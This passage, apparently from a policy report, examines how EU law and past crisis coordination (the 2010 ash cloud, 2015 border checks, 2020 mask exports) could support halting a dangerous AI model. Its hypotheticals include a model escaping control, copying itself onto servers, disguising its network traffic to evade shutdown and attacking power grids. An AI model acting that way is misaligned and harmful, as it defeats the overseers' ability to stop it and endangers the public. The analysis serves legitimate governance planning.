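The clause's history helps explain why Article 222 covers the prevention of terrorism but not of disasters. The clause began in the European Convention of 2002 and 2003, which drafted a constitution for the Union soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Myrdal and Rhinard trace the addition of disasters to Michel Barnier, who chaired the working group on defence and wanted the Union to play a larger part in civil protection. The solidarity declaration that leaders adopted after the Madrid bombings of 2004 still covered only terrorism.

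The final article treats terrorism and disasters separately, and for terrorism it also requires the Union to protect civilians and democratic institutions from attack. Myrdal and Rhinard infer that states may have stronger obligations to each other over terrorism than over disasters.

Some AI emergencies could count as terrorism. The 2014 decision takes its definition of a terrorist attack from EU criminal law, and Martino notes that this includes a group's threat to destroy a government facility in order to destabilise a country. A 2017 directive has since updated the definition and added serious attacks on computer systems. If extremists threatened to use an AI system to attack Europe's hospitals unless a government met their demands, the Union would not have to wait for an attack before acting.

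A terrorist offence requires people with a terrorist aim, so it would not cover a model that escaped because of an engineering mistake, or a company that trained a dangerous model to sell it. Calling either case terrorism might allow preventive action under the clause, but a judge would be unlikely to agree.

A government might still rely on the words "may have" in the decision's definition of a disaster to argue that the duty to assist disaster victims includes prevention. But the separate wording on terrorism would then add very little. The decision also limits a response to immediate consequences, as the UCPM's rules do.

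Even for terrorism, the Union may not be able to do all that the word "prevent" implies. The decision sets out a procedure for invoking the clause after an attack but not before one. The Union would have to rely on its ordinary counter-terrorism work, such as analysis by Europol, and national police would make any arrests.

### Why no government has invoked it

Many of Myrdal and Rhinard's interviewees accepted that governments might invoke the solidarity clause even for fairly common natural disasters, to be sure of a well-resourced response. However, Reyes Castro (2023), writing for Finabel, a centre that promotes cooperation between European armies, called the use of the solidarity and mutual defence clauses "almost negligible". He identified only one case, France's use of the mutual defence clause in 2015.

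Martino gave the most convincing explanation in 2016. Countries hit by floods or fires already know how to ask for help through the UCPM, and the help usually comes. Invoking the solidarity clause then adds a political signal and, in theory, the possibility of going to court, but no extra funds or guaranteed equipment. A government can also benefit from the IPCR without invoking the clause, as Italy did in March 2020 when Croatia, then holding the Presidency, activated it in full for COVID-19.

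Governments kept the clause weak at least partly by choice. Martino reports that during the negotiations most of them showed little interest in defining its purpose clearly and preferred to limit the Union's influence. He also saw a risk that some would spend less on their own emergency services if they could count on European solidarity.

Pride may also discourage governments from invoking the clause. A prime minister who invokes it has to declare that the crisis clearly overwhelms the country, which is uncomfortable to admit to voters and financial markets. She can ask for firefighting planes without making that declaration.

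An emergency that struck many countries at once would strain the clause as it does the UCPM. If ten governments invoked the clause in one afternoon, each would owe assistance to the other nine, and the decision has no rule for which of them should receive assistance first.

An AI emergency might still give a government a reason to be the first to invoke the clause. The Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) works well partly because everyone knows how to respond to disasters such as forest fires. If nobody is sure which office is responsible for an AI emergency, a formal invocation would oblige the Commission and the High Representative to review all the Union's instruments and report on what was missing. It would also bring the emergency before ministers even if the Presidency did not consider it urgent.

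### Why France chose mutual defence in 2015

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers from the Islamic State group killed 130 people in and around Paris. Three days later, France invoked Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union instead of Article 222, even though Article 222 expressly covers terrorist attacks and the Council had adopted the rules for using it in 2014.

Article 42(7) is the mutual defence clause. If a member state suffers "armed aggression on its territory", the others owe it aid and assistance "by all the means in their power". Agosti (2025) describes the clause as horizontal, reciprocal and intergovernmental, meaning that governments owe help directly to each other and arrange it among themselves. The clause protects the special position of neutral states such as Ireland, and NATO remains the basis of collective defence for its members.

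France's choice makes sense given what it needed. Its police and hospitals were under great strain but still working, so France would have struggled to claim that the attacks had clearly overwhelmed them. Operations abroad had stretched its armed forces. According to the Greek outlet Parapolitika, most member states increased their contributions to existing missions within weeks, which let France move troops home and to the coalition fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Article 222 would have been a poor fit for this kind of help because the 2014 decision covers assistance inside the Union and excludes defence.

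The mutual defence clause also let France negotiate with each government without putting the Commission in charge of finding instruments. It fitted President François Hollande's message that France was at war better than a request for disaster assistance would have.

The invocation left other governments unsure what they were obliged to do. Their ambassadors on the Political and Security Committee, which handles foreign and security policy, asked the Council's lawyers to explain the obligations, as the Clingendael Institute's *Historical and legal context* recounts. Hollander and van Loon describe the clause as binding once a state has activated it, but they too say each government decides what kind of assistance to give.

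In an AI emergency, the choice between the solidarity clause and the mutual defence clause, Article 42(7), would depend heavily on who was behind it. Fazio argues that Article 42(7) covers cyberattacks, and the European Parliament said in 2012 that a severely damaging attack on critical infrastructure from an external source could qualify. Lisbon could invoke mutual defence if a foreign state had used an AI system to black out Portugal, but not if a company had lost control of the system, because there would be no aggressor.

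Finding out might take weeks, but Portugal could invoke Article 222 on the first day without accusing anyone. Fazio cites work by Elie Perot suggesting that states could respond to a serious hybrid attack first under Article 222, then under Article 42(7), and finally through NATO if matters get worse. The EEAS factsheet *Article 42(7) TEU* confirms that the two EU clauses may operate in parallel.

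Governments have practised this to some extent. Parapolitika reports that ambassadors held three exercises in 2021 on hybrid threats, cyberattacks and the connection between the clauses. Ministers were due to hold a large cyber exercise in early 2022, but its date coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and it never took place.

In April 2026, EU leaders again discussed how mutual defence should work. *EU leaders discuss mutual assistance pact amid NATO doubts* (Bayer and Gray, 2026) reported that Latvia wanted to keep "maximum flexibility" and let the threatened state determine what help it needed. Applying that approach to the solidarity clause would strengthen Portugal's position against Sweden, because Declaration 37 leaves the choice of help to the state providing it.

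### The proposed Emergency Security Protocol

Ursula von der Leyen made her proposal of 16 September 2026 in response to attacks that fall short of war. In August, a drone carrying 1.8 kilograms of explosive was found beside a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport, and Germany blamed Russia. Governments called together after such an incident would try to agree on a response, discourage further attacks and limit the damage.

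The protocol would be much easier to use than the solidarity clause. A serious threat would be enough, and a government would not have to show that it was a victim, exhaust other options or admit to being overwhelmed. But it would also be promised less help, since von der Leyen's outline contains no duty to assist.

EU defence ministers held what Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, called "a very initial discussion" of the proposal on 28 September, according to Anews. She described NATO's Article 4, the model for the proposal, as "just consultations" and said the protocol should go further by setting out which tools states could use against aggression below the threshold of an armed attack. Governments generally liked the idea but did not want it to compete with NATO, and Kallas told reporters that it should work "hand in hand" with the alliance, Daily Sabah reported.

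Critics doubt that Europe needs another instrument. The French magazine Le Taurillon's *Face aux attaques hybrides l'UE veut son propre « article 4 »* (2026) noted that EU leaders themselves had pointed out in October that a state could already request help under the Union's measures against hybrid threats. The magazine would have preferred the Commission to finish the work on Article 42(7), which has no agreed procedure for starting or organising a response.

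The EU's own security research institute, EUISS, is more favourable but has similar concerns. *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (1 December 2026) argues that the difficulty is getting existing arrangements to work together. The institute thinks urgent consultations would be worthwhile if governments planned ahead and had a graduated set of responses and a shared assessment of the threat. It leaves open who would draw up the options and who would choose between them.

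Those questions remained open on 2 December, when Kallas said the protocol was still in development and would form part of a new European security strategy. In September, officials had hoped to publish the strategy in October. The measures under consideration include tougher sanctions on Russia, more intelligence sharing, and limits on Russian diplomats and tourist visas, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *The European Union is preparing its own immediate response mechanism* (2026).

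Most of these measures would put pressure on a hostile government. They might be useful if Russia had directed an AI system against a European power grid, although sanctions would not disconnect the system. If a developer had accidentally lost control of its model, intelligence sharing would be the most relevant measure. Any power to order a halt would depend on the protocol's legal basis, which the Commission has not yet explained.

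## Coordinating national stoppages in past crises

Governments have never jointly halted an AI system, so the best evidence of how they might do it comes from crises in which they stopped or restricted something else. In April 2010 they grounded most of Europe's air traffic because of volcanic ash. In 2015 several governments brought back checks at borders that had been open for years, and in early 2020 governments restricted mask exports and closed borders. Each time, national authorities acted first under their own powers, and the EU then tried to coordinate their measures.

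### The ash cloud of April 2010

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began erupting explosively on 14 April 2010, and the wind carried its ash towards the British Isles and mainland Europe. Ash can stop a jet engine, and in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost power in all four engines while flying through an ash cloud over Indonesia. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, therefore advised avoiding any ash cloud, however thin. In practice the limit was 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, according to *Eyjafjallajökull eruption in 2010* (Petursdottir, Reichardt and colleagues, 2020).

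Accounts differ on who closed their airspace first. FlightGlobal names air traffic control centres in Scandinavia, such as Bodø and Stockholm, while Petursdottir and colleagues name Ireland and the United Kingdom. Within 48 hours the closures had spread to Germany, northern France and Poland. According to *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis* (Alemanno 2010), 17 EU states had closed their airspace completely and two had closed part of it at the peak, on 17 and 18 April. Traffic fell by 79 per cent from its usual 28,000 or so flights a day.

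National authorities stopped flights in much of Europe almost simultaneously, without any minister in Brussels having to arrange it, because they had agreed years earlier on how to respond to volcanic ash. They all followed the same ICAO guidance and used the same forecast, which a centre in London updated every six hours. Eurocontrol, an international organisation that manages air traffic flows and has members outside the EU, held teleconferences for them from the first day.

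Restarting flights was much harder. Airlines sent up test flights, reported no damage and accused the authorities of excessive caution. But no government wanted to be the first to depart from the ICAO guidance, and if a plane had crashed in newly reopened airspace, the minister responsible would have had little defence. Over the weekend of 17 and 18 April, the Commission worked on a common approach with Eurocontrol and Spain, which held the Presidency. Alemanno points out that the Commission was acting outside its competence, since only member states can open or close their airspace.

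Transport ministers met by videoconference on Monday 19 April. Their communiqué, the Council of the EU's *Communication of the Extraordinary Council of Transport* (2010), welcomed Eurocontrol's decision that morning to divide the sky into three zones. Nobody would fly in the zone closest to the ash plume, and flights could resume without restriction where there was no ash. National authorities would coordinate their decisions on whether to allow flights in the zone between, where some ash remained.

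The agreement did not legally bind any government, but it took effect the next morning. Ireland's transport minister told the Irish parliament that the country's aviation authority applied it immediately (Oireachtas, 2010). By 22 April, Eurocontrol was handling 27,284 flights a day, compared with 28,578 two weeks earlier.

The ministers were only partly responsible for this, because the cloud had begun to disperse and some countries at its edge had reopened their airspace before the videoconference. Still, the recovery was quick after five days of deadlock. By then, airlines had cancelled more than 100,000 flights, disrupting the journeys of about ten million passengers and losing an estimated €1.3 billion in revenue.

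Regulators also changed the ash limit for safe flying during the crisis. Britain's aviation authority consulted scientists, airlines and engine manufacturers, and that spring the limit rose tenfold, to 2 milligrams per cubic metre. On 4 May ministers asked for binding EU-wide limits, according to the European Parliament's *Volcanic ash crisis* (2010). A year later the Commission reported that a single limit was not feasible in the short term because ash differs between eruptions. The EU's aviation safety agency planned instead to start requiring engine manufacturers to tell airlines how much ash their engines could tolerate (European Commission's *Volcanic ash disruption* (2011)).

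### The aviation crisis cell

The Commission and Eurocontrol set up the European Aviation Crisis Coordination Cell (EACCC) on 19 May 2010, while the volcano was still erupting. Eurocontrol's *The EACCC* describes how the cell collects and shares information, proposes measures and works with crisis teams in each country. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/123* (2019) lists the cell's permanent members, who include the Commission, the military, airports, airlines and a representative of the member states. Each government also names a contact person and must help that person get information from its crisis teams, including those outside aviation. The regulation gives the cell no power to close airspace.

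In April 2011 the cell took part in an exercise that involved 77 airlines and simulated an eruption of Grímsvötn, another Icelandic volcano. EUROCONTROL's *Outcomes of the 2011 volcanic ash crisis exercise* (2011) reported that 70 per cent of planned flights would have taken off under the revised procedures, three times the share during the 2010 eruption. National authorities still applied the procedures differently.

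Grímsvötn did erupt a few weeks later. Airlines cancelled about 500 flights in north-western Europe on the worst day reported, and disruption then moved to Germany, according to the BBC's *Q&A* (2011). In *Statement to the press by Vice-President Kallas on Grimsvötn volcanic ash* (2011), Siim Kallas, then the transport commissioner, said that the new procedures were working. He acknowledged that the ash and the weather were different this time, so it is hard to tell how much the cell contributed.

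### Border checks and relocation in 2015

More than a million people sought asylum in the EU in 2015, most arriving through Greece or Italy and many hoping to reach Germany or Sweden. Germany reintroduced checks on its border with Austria on 13 September. Austria and Slovenia followed within days, and Hungary, Sweden and others later in the autumn. All belong to the Schengen area, where travellers normally cross borders without showing a passport. The Schengen rules let a government bring back checks immediately in an emergency, as long as it informs the Commission and the other members.

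Each government's border checks increased the pressure on its neighbours. If Germany slowed arrivals, more people would be waiting in Austria, which would then have a reason to slow arrivals at its own southern border.

Political coordination started more slowly. The Luxembourg Presidency opened an IPCR monitoring page in mid-September. According to EUISS, it moved to information-sharing on 30 October, five days after a Commission meeting on the Western Balkans route had increased the pressure to do so. On 9 November, eight weeks into Germany's checks, ministers moved to full activation so that regular roundtables could improve coordination (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2015).

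The roundtables did not end the checks. In May 2016 the Council recommended that Austria, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway limit their checks to particular borders and to six months at a time. It renewed the recommendation until November 2017, after which governments continued checks on other legal grounds. Germany was still checking travellers from Austria ten years after it started.

Ministers did adopt a binding measure on a related problem, how to share responsibility for asylum seekers. Article 78(3) TFEU lets the Council take provisional measures to help a member state facing a sudden inflow of people from outside the Union. On 9 September, the Commission proposed that other states take in 120,000 people, in addition to the 40,000 governments had already agreed on. The Council adopted the measure 13 days later, on 22 September, as *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1601* (2015).

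Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the decision. Jean Asselborn, the Luxembourg minister who chaired the meeting, said he would have preferred consensus, according to another statement by the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU (2015). But the decision needed only a qualified majority, so it also bound those four governments.

Hungary and Slovakia challenged the relocation decision at the Court of Justice of the EU. One question in the case was whether ministers were bound by the conclusions of the European Council, where national leaders had wanted consensus on relocation. The Court dismissed the challenge in September 2017 and held that the leaders could not change the treaty's voting rules. In an AI halt, a call by the leaders for unanimity would therefore not give each government a veto if the treaty allowed ministers to decide by majority.

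The relocation decision passed the vote and survived the court case, but governments relocated far fewer people than planned. They had to state regularly how many people they could take, and the Commission published the figures. By mid-March 2016 they had relocated 937 people, and they eventually relocated about 35,000 of the 160,000 originally planned. Poland had voted for the decision, but a new government took office in autumn 2015 and Poland relocated nobody. Hungary also took nobody, and Czechia took twelve people.

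Some governments' refusal to take part explains only part of the shortfall. The scheme covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually succeeded, arrivals in Greece fell sharply after an agreement with Türkiye in March 2016, and ministers set aside 54,000 of the places for other uses. Willing governments were also slow. By 8 October 2015, only six had offered staff to the EU's asylum agency, and the agency had received 81 of the 374 experts it needed.

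In April 2020 the Court ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had broken EU law by ignoring the relocation scheme. It rejected their argument that Article 72 TFEU, the reservation for law and order, allowed this. They could have refused particular people they had good reason to consider dangerous, but not the whole scheme. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a halt against a government that cites national security, at least in the areas Article 72 covers. However, it came two and a half years after the scheme had expired.

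### Masks and borders in 2020

National restrictions on medical supplies began the day after the IPCR moved to full mode for COVID-19. France requisitioned masks on 3 March 2020, and on 4 March Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, including to other member states. Italy had already asked its neighbours for masks. Health ministers discussed the restrictions in Brussels on 6 March but did not end them.

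The French measures affected Mölnlycke, a Swedish medical company that kept millions of masks in a warehouse in Lyon, some of them for customers in Italy and Spain. The French authorities held the masks for weeks, until Sweden's government intervened. A company that rents servers abroad could face the same problem in an AI emergency, because the host country's government can reach them first.

The Commission responded with a binding rule on 14 March. Companies needed national authorisation to export masks, gloves, visors and protective clothing from the Union, while trade between member states was supposed to remain free. The Commission could adopt the rule quickly because foreign trade is one of the few fields of exclusive EU competence, and trade law already let it act against shortages of essential goods.

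Germany relaxed its ban on 12 March and withdrew it on 19 March. The Commission had threatened legal action, but the new export rule also gave Germany a practical reason to give way. Germany had worried partly that traders would buy up masks and sell them outside Europe, and the rule addressed this without cutting off Italy. The rule expired in late May. In its last month, national authorities approved about 95 per cent of more than 1,300 applications, according to the Commission, so by then the rule was screening exports rather than banning them.

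Border closures followed a similar course, though without a binding rule. Countries including Denmark, Poland, Czechia and Germany closed or restricted their borders in mid-March, and lorries carrying food and medical supplies waited in queues tens of kilometres long. On 23 March the Commission asked governments to set up "green lanes" where lorries would cross within 15 minutes, including any health check. Most of the long queues disappeared over the following weeks.

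Leaders did start one restriction together when they agreed on 17 March to stop non-essential travel into the EU for 30 days. Governments applied it under their own laws, nearly all within days. Ireland stayed out because it shares a common travel area with the United Kingdom. This did little to weaken the restriction, since travellers from Dublin to the continent had to pass a border check on arrival.

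By autumn 2020, governments were restricting travel within Europe by different criteria, so the same region might count as safe in one country and dangerous in another. On 13 October the Council adopted a recommendation on common criteria. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control would publish a weekly map, colouring each region by its number of new infections, the share of tests that were positive and the amount of testing. A region was green if it had fewer than 25 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks and fewer than 4 per cent of tests were positive. Under the recommendation, governments should not restrict travel from green regions and, in principle, should not refuse entry to people from other member states.

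The recommendation did not bind governments, which could still choose between tests, quarantine and other measures for regions that were not green. Many used the map, but some kept their own lists. Belgium banned non-essential travel in January 2021. The following month the Commission wrote to six governments, including those of Belgium and Germany, to complain that their restrictions went too far.

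### What made coordination work

The table compares four attempts at coordination from these crises.

| Attempt | Common standard | Who could check compliance | Did governments want the same thing? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening airspace, April 2010 | Three zones based on one ash forecast | Eurocontrol, flight by flight | Yes | No |
| Relocating asylum seekers, from September 2015 | A number of people for each state | The Commission, by counting transfers | No | Yes |
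| Controlling mask exports, March 2020 | One list of products that needed authorisation | National customs authorities | Mostly, once exports from the EU were under control | Yes |
| Restricting travel, October 2020 | One map of infection rates | The Commission, largely from governments' own reports | Partly | No |

Compliance depended more on what governments wanted than on whether a measure was legally binding. Governments followed the non-binding airspace agreement overnight, while several disregarded a binding relocation decision for two years. By 19 April 2010 every transport minister had stranded voters and an airline losing money, and a common rule gave them all political cover to reopen airspace. In 2015 the Hungarian government opposed relocation in principle and gained support at home by saying so.

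A shared technical standard helped because ministers only had to determine which zone the forecast put their airspace in, instead of making a political decision about whether flying was safe. The standard did not have to be perfect. The three zones worked well enough even though regulators raised the ash limit tenfold in a single spring and still could not agree on a permanent one a year later.

Setting a standard under pressure carries some risk. In 2010 airlines were losing money every day, and Petursdottir and colleagues warn that the public may trust scientific advice less if it seems to serve a short-term political aim. People would be similarly suspicious if an AI developer's engineers helped define when its model was safe to restart.

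Eurocontrol could see within minutes whether a country had opened its airspace by checking whether planes were flying through it, which made countries' promises believable. But measurement could not replace agreement. The relocation figures showed everyone that Hungary had taken in no asylum seekers, and the Hungarian government did not mind that others knew.

These cases are few and differ in many other ways, but they suggest that a standard and a way to check it are most useful among governments that already want roughly the same outcome. The 2020 export rule also shows that the Union can sometimes change what a government wants, by removing the fear that led it to act alone.

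### Why an AI halt would be harder

Most national measures in these crises had some value on their own. When France closed its airspace in 2010, it protected planes over France whether or not Spain did the same. A country that took in asylum seekers helped those people even if its neighbour refused.

A national halt may have very little value unless every other member state joins it. If 26 member states shut down every copy of a model that is attacking power grids, but one leaves a copy running, the model could continue its attacks over the internet from that country and might copy itself back onto servers elsewhere. Ireland's absence from the 2020 travel restriction mattered little because other countries could check travellers from Dublin. They could similarly try to block network traffic from a data centre, but a capable system might disguise its traffic or route it through another country.

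The problem is less severe for some kinds of halt. A partial shutdown could still slow a model that needs a lot of computing power, and withdrawing a commercial service in 26 countries would protect most of its users there. A training run usually uses one data centre or a few, so the other governments would mainly have to stop the company from moving the run to their territory.

Few member states host large amounts of the computing power that advanced AI needs. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have some of Europe's biggest data-centre markets. This could make a halt easier to organise, because the Presidency might have to persuade only a few governments rather than all 27. In 2010, by contrast, reopening a flight from Helsinki to Madrid required the agreement of every country along the route.

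It could also make the politics worse. The few host states would suffer most of the harm, in lost business and possibly in power cuts, while the others could support a halt with little to lose. If the host states lost a vote in the Council, it would be like relocation in 2015, when the governments that objected most had to do the work. The two-year delay in relocating people was damaging, but a delay of only two days in stopping a model that could copy itself might make the halt pointless.

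Governments halting AI would also have no equivalent of the ash forecast. Scientists could measure the ash in a cubic metre of air, though they were less sure how much an engine could take. Evaluators can test what a model can do, but governments have not agreed on a test score at which they would all switch it off. Governments also could not monitor compliance the way Eurocontrol monitored flights. Officials could check whether a public chatbot still answered questions, but a private copy on a rented server might look from outside like any other heavy computing job. To find such copies, they would need inspections, records from cloud companies or readings of electricity use, and even those could miss a small one.

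Governments' interests might be closer than they were in 2015 if the model was already causing blackouts, since no government wants its grid to fail. Their interests would probably be furthest apart before any harm had occurred, when a halt could do the most good. The 2010 airspace closure is the more hopeful comparison. Governments accepted huge losses to prevent a crash that had not happened, because they had agreed on the rule before they knew whose airlines would lose money.

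### The case for the existing machinery

Judging the EU's crisis coordination only by the first days of each crisis would be unfair. National ministers have the legal powers and answer to their own voters, so they will usually act before the EU does, and sometimes they should. A German official with good evidence on a Friday that an AI model was escaping should not wait for a roundtable on Monday. Once governments have acted, they need to correct quickly any measures that harm their neighbours.

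By that standard the record is better. Governments replaced the blanket flight bans after five days, Germany lifted its mask ban after 15, and lorries were moving again within weeks. These corrections might have happened without the EU, but probably more slowly. In 2010 each government was waiting for someone else to go first, and a meeting can break that kind of deadlock. Siim Kallas went further, claiming that the crisis would have gone quite differently if the EU had already had a central manager for its air traffic network (European Commission's *Volcanic ash cloud crisis* (2010)). He was promoting that reform at the time, so his claim deserves some caution.

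Shared information was useful even when governments disagreed about what to do with it. In 2015, officials in Slovenia needed to know how many people were coming through Croatia, whatever they thought of relocation. In 2020, travellers and journalists could use the infection map to see when a government was restricting a region with few cases. In an AI emergency, a common list of known copies would help even a government that did not join the halt, because it would still want to protect its own networks.

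Governments also created new crisis arrangements after each crisis. They had the aviation cell in place five weeks after the eruption began, and the IPCR's legal text followed the migration crisis. Under health rules adopted in 2022, the Commission can formally recognise a public health emergency at Union level, which can lead to IPCR activation and other measures (European Commission's *Crisis management*). Hungary's proposal for national contact points on losses of control would give AI something like the aviation cell's network of contacts, but those contacts would still need a body like Eurocontrol to tell them what was running and where.

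## Finding a legal power to order a halt

Even with a complete list of the servers running a dangerous model, governments would need a law that lets someone order the model's removal. An IPCR roundtable can work out what the order should contain, but another institution has to issue it. The table shows the three most likely routes in EU law.

| Legal act | Who starts the process | Who decides | What they can order |
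|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 92, 93 and 101 | The AI Office | The Commission, without a vote by governments | Access to a model, measures to reduce risk, restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| Article 122(1) TFEU | The Commission, with a proposal | The Council, by qualified majority | Measures "appropriate to the economic situation" |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | The Commission, with a proposal | The Council, by qualified majority | Mainly that governments keep goods, services and people moving |

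The AI Act offers the quickest route from crisis coordination to a legal power, because the Commission already sits at the roundtable and can use its powers over AI models without waiting for Coreper or the ministers. The roundtable would give the Commission information, such as which countries had found copies, and some assurance that governments would support its decision.

Under Article 122, the Commission would have to turn the roundtable's conclusions into a legal proposal. Coreper would then prepare the vote. Ministers can vote in writing if every government agrees to skip the meeting, which could save a day or two. They can change the text against the Commission's wishes only unanimously, so the Commission would have a lot of control over what the order said.

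### The AI Act's powers over models

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It would normally start by asking the developer for documents. If those were not enough, or if it was investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. These experts may carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf, according to the passage of the preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

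Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. It can also ask the company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The evaluation condition applies only to the risk-reduction measures. On a plain reading, then, the Commission could ask for a withdrawal before it had finished evaluating the model, as long as that was "necessary and appropriate". This is odd, because withdrawal is more drastic. A developer would certainly ask a court why a milder measure was not enough. In an emergency, though, acting before the evaluation is finished could save the weeks it might take.

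The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company for ignoring it. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must first show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so the fine would come long after the emergency. Unlike EU competition law, Article 101 also has no daily penalty that grows until the company complies.

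The developer also has a right to be heard before the request. The AI Act borrows this right from the Union's product safety rules, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. That is too long to wait if a model is copying itself, but the same rules let authorities act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases. The developer could also ask the EU's courts to suspend the measure, but going to court does not suspend it automatically.

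These powers could be enough for a commercial model that only its developer hosts. The Commission could send its request on a Saturday, and the developer could shut off European customers the same day. Neither the Council nor any national parliament would have to vote.

The powers are much weaker if copies of the model are held elsewhere. Article 93 applies to the provider, usually the developer, and gives the Commission no power over a cloud company that only rents out the servers. Even a developer willing to comply might be unable to delete copies that other people had downloaded.

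Some developers could also dispute whether the rules apply to them yet. A company that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. The Commission might reply that this grace period covers the company's duties and does not protect a dangerous model from withdrawal, but no court has decided the question.

### Whether the Act reaches a training run

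The case against using Article 93 to stop a training run is strong. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to a product that customers can obtain. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity (SpringLex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*), and a model that is still training is not being supplied to anyone.

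On the other hand, some rules would make little sense if the Act did not cover training at all. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a very large model can also apply before training ends. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 also treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run.

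Both readings can be partly right. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe probably has to manage risks during training, and the AI Office can ask how it is doing so. If an evaluation raised serious concern, the Commission might argue that a pause in training was a measure to reduce the risk. A court would have to decide whether that argument could overcome the exclusion for development, and the developer would have a good chance of winning.

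The Commission would have more leverage over the finished product. It could warn the developer that it would keep the model off the EU market unless the developer paused training until the problem was solved. A company that expected to earn a fifth of its revenue in Europe would take that warning seriously, but it would mean little to one that planned to use the model only for its own research.

The Act's exclusion for development does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. A lawyer might argue that a cybersecurity test becomes a real-world one when the model breaks into another company's systems, as models did in 2026. But an accident in which a model gets out of its test environment does not fit the definition well.

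The AI Office would also need people who could judge an unfinished model. Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is a reasonable start, although they supervise several developers that are each far larger. In its July action plan, the European Commission acknowledged that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU.

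### Enforcement so far

Piotr Müller, the Polish member of the European Parliament who asked about staffing, was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber skills. At the time, the Commission depended on the company's goodwill. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the model, and Virkkunen pointed out that such access would become mandatory from August where necessary.

The Commission has since had several occasions to use its powers. When they took effect, it was already receiving information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. By early December, however, no news report showed that the Commission had ordered a model's withdrawal or fined a developer under these articles. The Commission may have sent requests for information without announcing them.

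In her annual speech on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen supported the American developers who wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models, and said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how Europe could help. This put her at odds with President Trump, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others to evaluate models and verify what companies do.

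Euronews' *Az EU csak álmodik az MI-fékezésről von der Leyen ígérete ellenére* (2026) reported mixed reactions among Members of the European Parliament, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe. The objection is fair for training runs, since the Commission can keep an American model off the European market but cannot stop an American company from training the next one in the United States. The objection is weaker for models already in use, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

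Four months is too short to conclude much. A regulator with new powers usually begins by asking questions, and the companies could stop their own agents, so the Commission had no obvious need to order a withdrawal. But it has not yet tested how quickly it could issue such an order, or whether a developer would obey one it disagreed with.

### Whether an AI halt is an economic measure

Article 122(1) TFEU lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation". The article gives serious shortages of particular goods, especially energy, as one reason for doing so. The Commission proposes the measures and the Council adopts them by qualified majority. The European Parliament has no vote, which makes the article quick to use but controversial.

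The Council has interpreted the words "economic situation" broadly. It used Article 122 for loans to protect jobs during the pandemic, a levy on energy companies' exceptional profits in 2022 and €150 billion of defence loans in 2025. In December 2025 it used the article to prohibit the return of the Russian central bank's frozen assets. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the ban, but the Council adopted it nine days after the Commission proposed it.

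That ban is probably the most helpful precedent for a halt. It stopped private companies, above all the Belgian financial firm Euroclear, from doing something they might otherwise have been obliged to do. The Council justified freezing the assets by the economic damage that Russia's war was causing in Europe, even though the security motive was obvious. Ministers might be able to justify halting an AI model in the same way if it threatened the economy.

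An AI-driven blackout would fit Article 122 best. A model that repeatedly brought down Europe's grids would cause severe difficulties in the supply of electricity, and stopping the model would be a direct way to end them. The Council has already used this article to make countries save electricity. A 2022 regulation required them to cut consumption by 5 per cent during peak hours that winter and let them choose how.

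A model that had escaped but done no damage would be a harder case. The Commission could argue that banks, ports and power companies were about to suffer serious disruption, and that the Council does not have to wait for a shortage. The 2022 gas measures were also partly preventive. But ministers could then see Russia cutting its deliveries week by week, whereas the evidence of an economic threat from an escaped model might be only a few engineers' estimates.

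A dangerous training run would fit Article 122 worst. If the fear was that the finished model could help someone build a biological weapon, the purpose of a halt would be to protect lives. A pandemic would also harm the economy, but so would almost any disaster, and Article 122 would have no limits if economic harm were enough. The Court of Justice judges a measure's legal basis by its aim and content, so it would probably reject an attempt to present the halt as a way of saving electricity.

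The European Parliament would probably object. It went to court in 2025 over the defence loans because it thought the Council had used Article 122 to bypass Parliament. A judgment against an AI halt would come too late to affect the emergency, but the developer could then seek compensation for its losses. Ministers might still accept that risk if the danger was serious enough.

### The gas regulation as a model

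Although nine days is fast for EU law, it is a slow response to an escaped model. One way to save time might be to follow the example of Regulation (EU) 2022/1369, which the Council adopted under Article 122 when Russia was cutting gas deliveries. Governments agreed on the rules first and left the decision to make them compulsory for later.

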